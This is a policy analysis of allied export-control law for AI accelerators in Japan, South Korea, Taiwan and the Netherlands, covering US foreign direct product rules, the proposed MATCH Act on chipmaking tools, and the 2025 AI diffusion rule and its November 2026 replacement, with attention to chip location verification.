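Japan's controls are based on the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949, which it substantially amended in 1987 after Toshiba Machine's illegal sales to the Soviet Union. Article 48 requires licences for controlled goods and Article 25 for controlled technology. The government can add goods that the international regimes don't cover if it considers that exporting them would obstruct "international peace and security", and it cited these powers for the 2023 controls.

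The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) maintains a list of foreign buyers that might be involved with weapons of mass destruction. It added 42 buyers in January 2025, and officials told CSIS that they were planning a second list for buyers that might divert goods to military uses. Japan's end-use and services controls also concern weapons. These lists and controls would probably not cover a Chinese cloud company with no known military connection.

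Japan also has little power over what its companies do abroad. In 2019 it began requiring individual licences for sales of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. A World Bank analysis found that Japanese firms responded by moving production to their South Korean subsidiaries. This was legal, but it undermined the restriction. A Japanese location rule for accelerators could have the same weakness, because a company could sell them from a warehouse in Singapore without bringing them to Japan.

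METI has separate divisions for policy, licensing and administration, and an inspection office that visits exporters. A non-governmental centre, CISTEC, supports the export-control system. The system is more specialized than it was when Japan accepted Toshiba Machine's false declarations, but that doesn't show how many violations the inspectors catch. METI's inspectors can examine a Japanese exporter's records, but to confirm that an accelerator is still in a Malaysian data centre, they would have to rely on the exporter's contract with the buyer or get the Malaysian government's help.

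### South Korea

During the Cold War, South Korea signed a memorandum with the United States to keep COCOM-controlled goods from communist countries, although it was not a COCOM member. Taiwan now similarly follows the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists without being a member.

Article 19 of South Korea's current law, the Foreign Trade Act, allowed the government to control only goods on the lists of the four international regimes until August 2024. An amendment then added goods covered by "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation", a term that could include an arrangement among a few states like that of 2023. CSIS observed in March 2025 that the government had not yet used this power for advanced chip technology. South Korea's revised list of September 2026 may have been the first such use.

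South Korea's other powers are narrower. Its list of restricted buyers is based on UN Security Council sanctions, and its end-use and services controls concern weapons of mass destruction. The government has been cautious partly because about 60 per cent of the country's chip exports in 2022 went to customers in China, including companies such as Apple that assemble products there. The United States increased the pressure in December 2024 by claiming control over certain South Korean chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, on the grounds that South Korea lacked equivalent controls.

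South Korea's trade ministry handles dual-use goods, while separate agencies handle military and nuclear items. The Korea Trade Security Administration supports the system, and the 2024 reform expanded its duties.

South Korea also has a strict law against industrial espionage. Companies that work with any of 76 "national core technologies" must secure their facilities and get government approval before exporting the technology. The law is the closest South Korean precedent for a domestic chip security rule, because it regulates sites inside the country. However, it protects the know-how of Korean manufacturers, so it would not obviously cover a cloud company that buys finished Nvidia servers.

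### Taiwan

Taiwan bases its controls on Article 13 of its Foreign Trade Act, which covers "strategic high-tech commodities". It copies its main dual-use list from the EU's and has additional lists for Russia and Belarus, North Korea and Iran. Taiwan is the only one of the four with a partly China-specific control on chip technology, which treats China as a restricted destination for 12 categories of wafer-making equipment.

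Taiwan has gone further than the other three allies in naming Chinese companies. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese exporters need a permit to supply them with controlled goods. When CSIS published its survey three months earlier, no ally had openly restricted such firms.

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 to comply with American rules, but in October 2024, before the listing, The Wire China reported that TSMC had been making chips for Sophgo, a Chinese design company that passed them to Huawei. Listing Huawei does not prevent this kind of evasion, because a different company places the order. A location check would not have helped much either, since the chips were meant for a Chinese customer from the start.

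Taiwan's end-use controls concern weapons of mass destruction, and its export-control law does not control services. Other laws restrict Taiwanese investment in Chinese chip factories and require some engineers to seek approval before visiting China. But a research institute funded by Taiwan's government found that Bitmain, a Chinese company, had got around these laws by employing Taiwanese engineers who worked remotely from Taiwan.

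Taiwan's International Trade Administration, part of the economics ministry, runs the licensing system and works with the defence and finance ministries on enforcement. The case against nine people over 130 Nvidia servers shows that Taiwanese authorities will pursue diversion of American-designed accelerators, but also that many of the servers can reach China before the authorities act.

### Could these governments require location verification today?

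A government could use export-control law to make exporters of accelerators check the chips' location. It could also require a location feature in every accelerator sold within its borders, but export-control law is not suited to that.

The American term "re-export" can make the allies' powers look weaker than they are. If a dealer in Japan sells Nvidia servers to a Malaysian company, the United States calls the sale a re-export, but for Japan it is an export, which Japan can license under its own law. Japan's authority largely ends once the servers arrive in Malaysia. If the Malaysian company then sells them to China, Japan can act only against the original exporter, for instance if that exporter broke a promise to monitor the servers.

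Almost all the answers in the table are inferences from the scope of each country's law. The exceptions are South Korea's power to attach conditions to licences and its procedure for resales, which Yulchon describes in its guide to the 2026 rules.

| | Location checks as a condition for exporting an accelerator | Control over resale after export | Location feature in accelerators sold at home |
|---|---|---|---|
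| Netherlands | Probably yes, because the EU list now covers advanced computing chips (inference) | Only through commitments by the exporter and buyer (inference) | Probably needs new law, most likely from the EU (inference) |
| Japan | Probably yes, if METI has listed the accelerator or adds it (inference) | Only through commitments by the exporter and buyer (inference) | Probably needs new law (inference) |
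| South Korea | Officials can set licence conditions; that these could include location checks is an inference | Exporters must consult the authorities if a buyer asks to resell; power over the buyer itself is doubtful (inference) | Probably needs new law (inference) |
| Taiwan | Probably yes, if its list covers the accelerator (inference) | Only through commitments by the exporter and buyer (inference) | Probably needs new law (inference) |

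To match the American bill, which exempts chips inside the United States, the allies would need only to license the accelerators that leave their territory and make the exporter responsible for checking them. They would not need domestic requirements, which would give the Netherlands the most trouble because a product rule that applied only there could obstruct trade within the EU's single market.

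Making location checks a licence condition would still be a new use of the allies' powers, since they have mostly added goods to control lists since 2023. Officials would also have to review exporters' reports, investigate missing chips and decide when to refuse further licences. An ally could adopt the condition quickly and then lack the staff or foreign cooperation to enforce it.

None of the four governments appears to have announced whether it would adopt location verification, although a statement in a ministry document or parliamentary record may have gone unnoticed abroad. Their broader positions offer limited guidance. Japan agreed with the United States in February 2025 to keep discussing how to align technology controls. South Korea's trade minister said in September 2024 that economic security "requires more than unilateral action". The Dutch trade minister opposed the MATCH Act,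 telling parliament that the Netherlands would not let another country dictate its policies, according to IBC World News' *Netherlands opposes US chip export control bill*.

Nvidia's location-check requirement for overseas cloud providers does not depend on any change in allied law, so some companies in these countries may have to accept the checks before their governments take a position.

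## Foreign direct product rules and the MATCH Act

The United States can sometimes control an ally's exports without waiting for the ally to change its law. US foreign direct product (FDP) rules require an American licence for certain goods made abroad, even if the goods never enter the United States. Since 2020 Washington has applied these rules to chips for Huawei, then AI accelerators, then chipmaking equipment. It has exempted some allies, which gives other governments a reason to adopt similar controls.

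The MATCH Act, which Congress may add to this year's defence bill, would give allies 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking tools for China. If they did not, the United States would impose its own controls on machines made in their countries.

### How the rules reach a chip made in Taiwan

An FDP rule applies only if a good meets both a production test and a destination test. The production test concerns what the maker used to produce it. The destination test concerns where it is going, who will receive it or what the buyer will do with it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), each rule covers a specific combination of goods and destinations, buyers or uses.

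Suppose TSMC makes an Nvidia accelerator in Taiwan. The chip meets the production test, because its design is American technology and TSMC makes it partly with American machines. If the buyer is a data centre in Shanghai, the chip also meets the destination test, so the seller needs an American licence. If the buyer is a Taiwanese company with a data centre in Taipei, the chip fails the destination test, so the rule does not apply.

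Replacing Nvidia with a Taiwanese designer would probably not change the result, because the designer would most likely use software from Synopsys or Cadence, and TSMC would still use American machines. The chips would fall outside the production test only if both the design software and the factory were free of the American technology that the rule covers.

The de minimis rule is a separate basis for American jurisdiction. The usual threshold is controlled American content worth 25 per cent of the finished product's value. A Dutch machine that sells for $100 million and contains $20 million of controlled American parts would fall below that threshold. An FDP rule could still cover the machine, because the production test does not depend on the parts' share of the price.

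The difference helps explain why the first Trump administration had to persuade the Dutch government to keep an ASML EUV machine from a Chinese customer. According to amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece opposing the act, the machine contained too little American content for Washington to block the sale on its own.

American jurisdiction over foreign companies works because those companies depend on the United States. American officers have no authority to stop a shipment at a Taiwanese airport, but ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that Washington could fine a company that broke the rules, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology. The last penalty is probably the most serious for a chipmaker, which needs spare parts and software updates to keep its factories running.

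### From Huawei to chipmaking tools

The United States first used an FDP rule against a major chip buyer in 2020, when it targeted Huawei, which designed advanced chips but relied on TSMC to make them. BIS required a licence for chips that TSMC made for Huawei with American technology, and TSMC stopped supplying the company. The rule's destination test covered only Huawei and its affiliates rather than all of China.

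In October 2022, BIS went much further by creating one FDP rule for advanced computing chips and another for goods going into supercomputers, and by expanding an existing rule for companies on the Entity List. It said it did so because manufacturers outside the United States make many of the chips it wanted to control. In 2023, it extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to more countries to make it harder for Chinese buyers to get them indirectly.

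In December 2024 BIS applied the same method to chipmaking equipment. One new FDP rule covered certain equipment going to China and other restricted destinations. Another covered a wider range of goods going to companies that BIS marked with a "Footnote 5" on the Entity List.

BIS also widened the production test so that a foreign machine could come under American jurisdiction if it contained an essential component, such as a chip, that could not have been made without American technology. Nearly all modern machines contain chips, and most chipmakers use some American software or equipment, so the wider test could cover almost any advanced tool.

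The new rules took effect on 2 December 2024, and companies had until the end of the month to comply with most of them. BIS invited public comments until 31 January 2025, but any ally that wanted to influence the first version had to do so in private talks before the rules took effect.

### Exemptions as a bargaining tool

The equipment rules of December 2024 exempted exports from more than 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea or Taiwan. A Dutch or Japanese company could therefore sell a tool under its own government's rules, whereas a South Korean company selling a comparable tool might also need an American licence.

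CSIS says South Korea was not exempted because it lacked equivalent controls, whereas the Netherlands and Japan had introduced theirs in 2023 and kept authority over their companies' exports. Taiwan did not qualify for an exemption either, even though it already restricted sales of wafer-making equipment to China. Washington may have considered those restrictions too narrow.

South Korea is the main producer of high-bandwidth memory, so it also had more to lose from BIS's controls on that memory, introduced at the same time. It has since added chipmaking equipment to its own control list, which should strengthen its case for an exemption from the equipment rules.

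The Dutch had already regained authority over some licences by matching an American rule. The United States had been requiring American licences for two of ASML's older DUV machines, the 1970i and 1980i. After the Netherlands updated its own controls, the Dutch government took over the licensing, according to a September 2024 ASML announcement cited by Amuse on X.

This kind of exemption benefits an ally because its own officials decide on each sale and its companies deal with only one licensing authority. But the ally could lose the exemption if it started approving sales that the United States opposed.

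### What the MATCH Act would do

The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines, their parts and their maintenance. It does not require any security feature on a chip, and neither the House nor the Senate text mentions location verification. It is relevant to chip security because it would put into law a method of making allies adopt American rules.

Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 2 April. Senator Pete Ricketts and three colleagues from both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 13 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) approved an amended version of the House bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April.

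Both bills as introduced would create two kinds of restriction:

- **Countrywide controls.** The United States and its allies would refuse licences to sell or service certain equipment anywhere in China. The equipment includes all DUV immersion lithography machines, which print finer patterns by placing a film of water between the lens and the wafer. It also includes several kinds of etching and deposition tools, and other equipment that China cannot make in large volumes to a comparable standard. Factories in China that foreign companies already own and operate would be exempt.
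- **Facility controls.** For certain Chinese facilities, the restrictions would cover almost any item that the United States can bring under its jurisdiction. These facilities include producers of advanced chips and any site belonging to Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or a Chinese maker of chip tools.

The definition of servicing is broad and includes repairs, remote diagnosis, software updates, training and maintenance advice. A Dutch engineer who explained by telephone how to recalibrate a machine would therefore be servicing it.

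The equipment list has changed since April. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that an amendment removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etch tools, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures, but left the main restrictions in place.

The process would begin as soon as the bill became law:

1. American officials would immediately open talks with every allied country that makes the covered equipment.
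2. Within 60 days, they would give Congress a list of the covered equipment and facilities.
3. Within 90 days, they would brief Congress on the talks and on incentives that might persuade allies to agree.
4. Within 150 days, they would report which allies had adopted controls with the same practical effect as the American ones.
5. For allies that had not, the Commerce Department would have to bring the equipment under American jurisdiction. It could do this directly, or by restricting how companies use the American components inside the machines. In ASML's case, these could include light sources that its subsidiary Cymer makes in San Diego.

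Officials could extend the 150-day deadline once, by up to 90 days. They would have to show that the delay served American national security and that the allied government was taking concrete steps to adopt matching controls. The Defense and Energy Departments would also have to agree.

Both texts would let the United States lift its controls on an ally that later adopted matching ones. If the United States then concluded that the ally had weakened its rules, it would have to reimpose the controls within 60 days. The texts differ mainly in how much discretion they would give American officials.

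| | House bill as introduced | Senate bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the allies | Officials certify that all of them have matched, or list those that have not | Officials make a separate certification for each country |
| Grounds for American controls | The ally has not matched | The ally has not matched, diplomacy has failed, and further delay would materially undermine US national security |
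| Servicing that would need an American licence | All servicing at covered facilities, if any ally has not matched | Servicing of equipment under the jurisdiction of an ally that has not matched |
| Expiry | After five years | None stated |

The Senate bill has a friendlier tone. It describes a negotiated agreement as "the best and most sustainable path to alignment" and calls for "positive incentives". But it creates no incentives, and its deadline is the same.

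The deadline would be tight even for a willing ally. Japan and the Netherlands took roughly six to eight months to bring their controls into force after the January 2023 understanding. This is longer than 150 days, though it might fit within the 240 days available with the extension. Both governments had also limited what their controls covered, whereas the MATCH Act would require them to match a list they had not written.

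### Using the same method for location verification

Congress could apply this procedure to accelerators with fairly few changes. The Commerce Department would set a standard for location checks, and allies would have a fixed period to make those checks a condition of their own export licences. The United States would exempt accelerators shipped from countries that did so. Shipments from other countries would need an American licence, with location checks as one of the conditions.

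American jurisdiction would continue after the first sale, so it could also cover resales abroad, which allies' own laws give them little power to control. But the June 2026 draft of the Chip Security Act omits the FDP power that was in earlier House drafts.

The destination test in the current rules mainly covers China and other places that Washington considers risky. Many shipments from Taiwan to Europe need no American licence, so officials would have no licence to attach a location check to. The United States would need to extend the test to most of the world, including its closest allies, or accept that some shipments would escape the requirement.

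Officials would also find it hard to decide which location checks count as equivalent. The MATCH Act's test is simpler because officials would mainly need to find out whether an ally refused licences for the same machines and factories.

A strict matching test could also rule out useful offers from allies. Amuse on X imagines the Dutch prime minister offering to immediately end servicing at the most important Chinese factories and to share intelligence about buyers, in return for continued sales to some older plants. The MATCH Act might prevent the president from accepting, even if he thought the deal was better for the United States. An ally might also offer to share customs records or host landmark servers instead of adopting the American location rule. If the law required equivalent rules, officials would have little discretion to accept.

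### The sponsors' case

The bill's supporters want American and allied toolmakers to face the same restrictions, and the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2026) argues that the bill would achieve this. If Applied Materials cannot sell a tool to a Chinese factory but a Japanese competitor can, the factory still gets the tool and Applied Materials loses the revenue. This concern helps explain why the bill covers servicing as well as sales.

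Supporters also say the existing controls have too many gaps. The House Select Committee on China found that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers sold $9.5 billion of equipment to Chinese state-owned companies in 2022 and $26.2 billion in 2024, according to amuse on X. The increase suggests the controls still allowed a lot of trade. It is weaker evidence that allied companies took American business, because the total includes American suppliers.

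Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that Chinese companies accounted for about 15 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 per cent in 2024. By one estimate, Chinese factories have 340 or more DUV lithography machines, over twice as many as at the end of 2023. SMIC uses such machines to make AI processors for Huawei.

These machines are not a full substitute for EUV. Industry insiders told the newspaper that only about 40 per cent of the chips SMIC makes in this way are usable, compared with a usual rate of about 80 per cent. The MATCH Act would make it harder for SMIC to compensate by adding machines, and a ban on servicing could gradually reduce the output of those it already has. The case for the bill is therefore stronger for advanced factories than for factories that make ordinary chips for cars and household appliances, though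 both use many of the same tools.

According to ChinaTalk, the United States used to introduce stricter controls first and give the Netherlands and Japan time to follow, but members of Congress now think the two countries have had enough time.

### Objections from the Netherlands and ASML

The Dutch government objects above all to another country controlling Dutch companies' exports. According to Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that each country was responsible for its own national security and export policy, and that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners". Omroep Brabant's *Wat is de Match Act en waarom maakt ASML zich zorgen* reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, has said the Netherlands cannot accept the MATCH Act taking effect. European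 governments made much the same argument in the 1982 pipeline dispute.

The Dutch government has also campaigned openly against the bill. During a visit to Beijing on 25 November, the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said the Dutch were focused on making sure it did not pass (Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. According to amuse on X, the government intends to ask the administration not to enforce the bill if it passes.

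Bart Groothuis, a Dutch politician, says it is a double standard for the United States to try to block European sales of chipmaking machines to China while letting American firms sell some AI chips there. American officials could reply that a machine helps China produce chips for years, whereas a chip sale is limited. But their willingness to license chips such as the H200 makes it harder to persuade allies to give up their own sales for security.

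ASML warns that the bill would encourage Chinese competitors. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that further restrictions would speed up China's development of rival technology. The company expects about 20 per cent of this year's sales to come from China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

ASML has a commercial interest in this argument, but some evidence supports it. The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. That growth happened under the existing controls, so a further ban might accelerate it. The growth also suggests that China would keep developing its own tools even if Congress dropped the bill.

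A lithography specialist who writes under the name Lithos Graphein told Hindustan Times that if ASML left China, a Chinese company could hire ASML's local staff, take its machines apart and study their data. The bill tries to slow Chinese toolmakers by cutting off their foreign components, but it could not stop them from learning from machines already in China.

### The European Union's Blocking Statute

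The EU has joined the Dutch in objecting to the bill, and it has a law against foreign rules of this kind. The Blocking Statute, Regulation 2271/96, forbids European companies to comply with foreign laws that the EU lists in an annex. European courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on those laws, and companies can sue to recover losses the laws cause. The European Commission can let a company comply if refusing would seriously damage the company's interests or the EU's.

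The EU wrote its blocking statute in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute would not cover the MATCH Act unless the EU added the act to its annex. ASML could then break European law by following the American restrictions, or lose access to American components by ignoring them.

Experience with Iran suggests that the American threat would probably prevail. In 2018 the EU updated the annex to cover the sanctions the United States was reimposing on Iran, but many large European companies left the country anyway because they could not risk losing American business. ASML depends on American parts and customers. The statute might therefore give the EU leverage, but it would do little to protect the company.

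### Germany, Japan and China

Germany has also raised objections with Washington, according to Freedom Bunker. German companies supply important parts for ASML's machines, including Zeiss's mirrors and lenses. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, explains European resistance more broadly. It argues that the bill depends on a shared view of security threats, whereas Europeans worry mainly about Russia and suspect the United States of being too accommodating towards it.

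Japan's government does not appear to have opposed the bill as publicly as the Dutch government has, although Japanese companies have at least as much to lose. Tokyo Electron earns a larger share of its revenue from China than ASML does. Japan may prefer to negotiate in private, so its silence is not evidence that it accepts the bill.

China can respond by putting pressure on the allies as well as on the United States. In 2025 the United States extended its end-user controls to affiliates of Chinese companies on its restricted lists. It later agreed to suspend this rule for a year, while Beijing suspended new controls on rare earths and restored trade from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Amuse on X regards the deal as proof that a president needs freedom to negotiate. The deal also shows that China can retaliate strongly enough to make Washington reconsider its controls. A smaller country such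 as the Netherlands would be less able to resist.

### The defence bill

By early December 2026 Congress had not decided whether to add the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. Three House committee chairmen called on 12 November for the bill to include it, and Ricketts's spokesperson told Zhang on 25 November that his office expected it to be included. After Jensen Huang testified to the Senate, Hindustan Times reported that the decision was still due in the next few weeks.

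The final terms were also unsettled. The Senate's proposed amendment to the defence bill keeps the 150-day deadline and the possible 90-day extension, according to amuse on X, while the House version allows 240 days. The White House has reportedly asked congressional staff to limit the bill to equipment for advanced chips. That would address part of the objection from industry groups, which warned Senate leaders in a letter on 16 October that technical definitions fixed in law would soon be out of date. The Dutch objection would remain, because the United States would still decide which machines a Dutch company may sell.

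## The country tiers of the 2025 AI diffusion rule and their repeal

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI diffusion rule, which required a licence to send advanced accelerators anywhere in the world, with exceptions for favoured partners and small orders. Countries in the middle tier could get more chips if their governments and companies accepted American security conditions, including location checks and protection against tampering. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026.

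### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) divided countries into three tiers. The middle tier contained about 120 countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*.

| Group | Members | Access to advanced accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured partners of the United States | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | No licence for most companies headquartered in the group, if they made certain promises |
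| Middle group | Most other countries, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates | Licences up to a national cap, with more for approved companies |
| Restricted countries | Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, plus Macau | BIS presumed that it would refuse |

BIS said it chose the 18 partners because their governments had taken steps to prevent diversion and their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. It published no test for either criterion, so a country outside the group could not tell what it would have to change to join.

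The rule treated the four main supplier states, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, as favoured partners. It therefore gave them little new reason to adopt chip security requirements of their own and instead put pressure on their customers.

To buy without a licence, a favoured company still had to promise to get BIS's permission before passing the chips to a firm located or headquartered outside the group. It also had to promise not to rent them to such a firm for training the most advanced AI models.

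### The caps, in H100s

BIS set the cap for a middle-group country at 790 million TPP. At 15,832 TPP for each H100, the cap works out as follows:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

The cap was a total for 2025 to 2027, and chips delivered before 2025 did not count toward it. It was the same for every country, so India and Luxembourg could each receive about 50,000 H100s. A country that bought faster chips would have reached the limit with fewer of them.

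Buyers in the middle group had several ways to get chips:

| Route | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s | What BIS required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 | A certificate from the buyer, but no licence |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million per country | 49,900 | A licence application with a purchase order |
| Ordinary licences, after assurances from the government | Up to 1.58 billion per country | 99,800 | A government commitment to protect the chips |
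| Approval of a company's data centres in one country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | A long list of security conditions |

Company approval was by far the largest reward. By 2027, one approved company could have had over six times as many chips in a country as the national cap allowed. Its chips would not have counted towards that cap, and a country could have had several approved companies. BIS based these companies' limits on the size of the computing clusters it thought developers would need to train the most advanced models, and kept the companies about a year behind.

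Companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country could apply for a single approval that covered data centres almost anywhere outside the restricted countries. They could put no more than 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside the favoured group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

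An American cloud company with a million H100s, for example, could have put 70,000 in Malaysia, while a competitor with 100,000 could have put only 7,000 there. The percentages favoured the largest companies, and the 50 per cent rule kept much of their investment at home. Both effects made it easier for other countries to suspect a commercial motive.

### What approved data centres had to do

To get the larger allowance, a company had to accept conditions that went well beyond those in the Chip Security Act:

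- It had to explain how it would verify that its chips had not left the authorized country. BIS's example was "ping times to nearby secure servers", which is delay-based location verification.
- It had to install software and hardware mechanisms to detect and defeat tampering by 15 January 2026.
- It had to agree a security plan for shipments with its chip supplier, check the stock on arrival and report any theft or loss within 30 days.
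- It had to report its inventory and customers to BIS twice a year, let officials review its records on site, and get an outside assessor to certify its security every year.
- It had to vet staff for past work for the Chinese government or military, and post guards or install an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.
- It had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies, and follow American limits on investing in Chinese technology even if it was not an American company.

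The transit condition would have helped to close the gap that location checks leave during shipping.

For the location condition, BIS asked only for an overview of the applicant's ability to verify where its chips were. It did not say how often a company should check, how precise the result should be or what should happen if a chip failed to respond. The condition also applied only to companies seeking approval for a single country. A favoured company with the wider approval had to tell BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries, but it did not have to show that it could verify their location. The tampering condition applied to both kinds of approval.

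The rule required less of governments than of companies. A government could get its country's cap raised, to at most double, by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips in line with American security interests. BIS did not specify what the assurance had to contain. The text was also inconsistent about company approvals. One passage required an arrangement between the two governments, while another provided only that BIS might seek assurances.

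These provisions did not require states to write American export rules into their own law. If the plan had worked, American security practices would have spread between data centres without making national laws more alike. The American licence exception of 2024, by contrast, rewards states that adopt equivalent controls.

### Objections and replies

Only ten of the EU's 27 members were favoured partners. The other 17 included Poland, Austria, Portugal and the Baltic states. This conflicted with the free movement of goods in the EU's single market. A Dutch company could have bought accelerators and resold them to a German company without a licence, but it would have needed American permission to sell them to a Polish company. The Polish company could not have avoided this by building in Germany, because the exemption depended on where a buyer had its headquarters.

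The European Commission protested on the day BIS announced the rule, saying the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Poland, Switzerland and Israel also complained about being placed in the middle group. Poland and Israel had grounds to expect a better placement, because Poland is a NATO ally that hosts American troops and Nvidia has a large research operation in Israel.

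Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, argued that the rule would weaken American leadership in AI without making the country any safer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security anticipated some of these objections in the rule. It said that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips, and that a worldwide licence requirement would let officials see where the chips were going. It argued that some risk of theft or diversion existed even in an allied country with strong export controls. The rule placed no new limits on using AI models over the internet, so a Polish firm could still have built products on American models.

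The argument about diversion was much stronger for Malaysia or Singapore, where investigators have traced large suspected losses, than for Poland or Switzerland. Access over the internet would have done little for a government that wanted computing power under its own control. BIS also did not explain why Portugal posed a greater risk than Spain.

Foreign governments had little opportunity to change the rule through the formal process. BIS invited comments only after publishing the rule, and the comment period ended on 15 May 2025, the same day companies had to start complying with most of it. The Federal Register (2025) records 67 comments.

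### Eighteen months without enforcement

In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It promised to formally withdraw the rule and issue a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". Countries in the middle group had already complained about this downgrade.

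Some companies had probably begun to prepare by then. In January the law firm Gibson Dunn had advised its clients to start work on the licence procedures, because it expected the rule's policy aims to appeal to Trump officials too (*BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*, 2025). The advice on timing proved wrong, though the new administration shared the concern about Chinese access to chips abroad.

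The promised replacement took a year and a half, and in the meantime the administration negotiated with individual buyers and governments. During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a very large AI data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. A GB300 is more than twice as powerful as an H100, so each company's allowance exceeded the cap the diffusion rule had set for a whole country over three years.

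Deals of this kind can be tailored to the buyer, but they are harder for outsiders to compare. A Malaysian company could work out from the diffusion rule how many chips it might get and what it would have to do, which it could not learn from an agreement between Washington and Abu Dhabi.

The old rule meanwhile remained in the regulations. This left companies unsure about the parts that repeated earlier BIS guidance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In January 2026, BIS even eased its policy on some sales to China, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), before it had formally removed the caps on countries such as Poland.

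### The rule of November 2026

The replacement rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS abolished the country groups, the caps, the control on AI models and the special approval for data centres. The requirements for location checks and tamper protection ended with that approval. The National Law Review lists no equivalent among the new rule's provisions, so location verification is again mainly up to Congress and Nvidia.

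BIS will decide case by case on the new licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement. Those criteria give the five governments a reason to improve their controls. However, BIS previously offered to double a national cap, and it has not attached a similarly specific reward to any particular step this time.

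Buyers with American headquarters are exempt from the licence requirement in these five countries if the seller reports each month on the chips, the parties and the final destination. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor can install in Malaysia without one. The diffusion rule also favoured companies from 18 other countries, but a Dutch or Japanese company in Malaysia now gets no exemption.

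The United Arab Emirates is not one of the five newly added countries, but sales there should still need a licence. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS restored its earlier licence requirements for several existing country groups. The UAE belongs to one of them, D:4, which covers countries that raise concerns about missile technology. The exemption for American buyers appears to apply only to the five added countries. If so, an American cloud company would need a licence for chips in Abu Dhabi but not in Kuala Lumpur.

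### Remote access, including in allied countries

The rule's other main control is the worldwide licence requirement for data centres that give companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP. It applies even to data centres in Tokyo or Amsterdam. The threshold covers the total across linked sites, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing a customer's work among several buildings.

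The duty also continues after the sale. If a company in Osaka buys 2,000 H100s for Japanese customers and later decides to rent 800 of them to a Chinese firm, it would need BIS's authorization before renting them out, because the 800 chips have a combined TPP of about 12.7 million. The seller has to warn buyers about this requirement in advance. It should also keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including checks on who owns those customers. If the data centre will not provide enough information, BIS expects the seller to resolve the problem before going ahead.

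Data centres that were already providing this much access have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Some commercial recommender systems, which select videos or products to show to users, are excluded, but companies have to file with BIS to use the exclusion.

Location checks cannot detect this kind of access, so the new control depends on operators knowing their customers and reporting honestly. A Chinese company that rented chips through an intermediary would still fall under the rule, but BIS might never find out. Workload verification, which the Senate's chip bill would direct officials to study, might eventually provide independent evidence.

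BIS also kept the part of the diffusion rule that gives its foreign direct product rule worldwide reach for advanced chips. A chip that TSMC makes for a data centre in Taipei can therefore be under American jurisdiction even when the seller needs no licence. To require location checks on accelerators in allied countries, BIS would have to add a licence requirement, but it would not first have to extend its jurisdiction over foreign-made chips.

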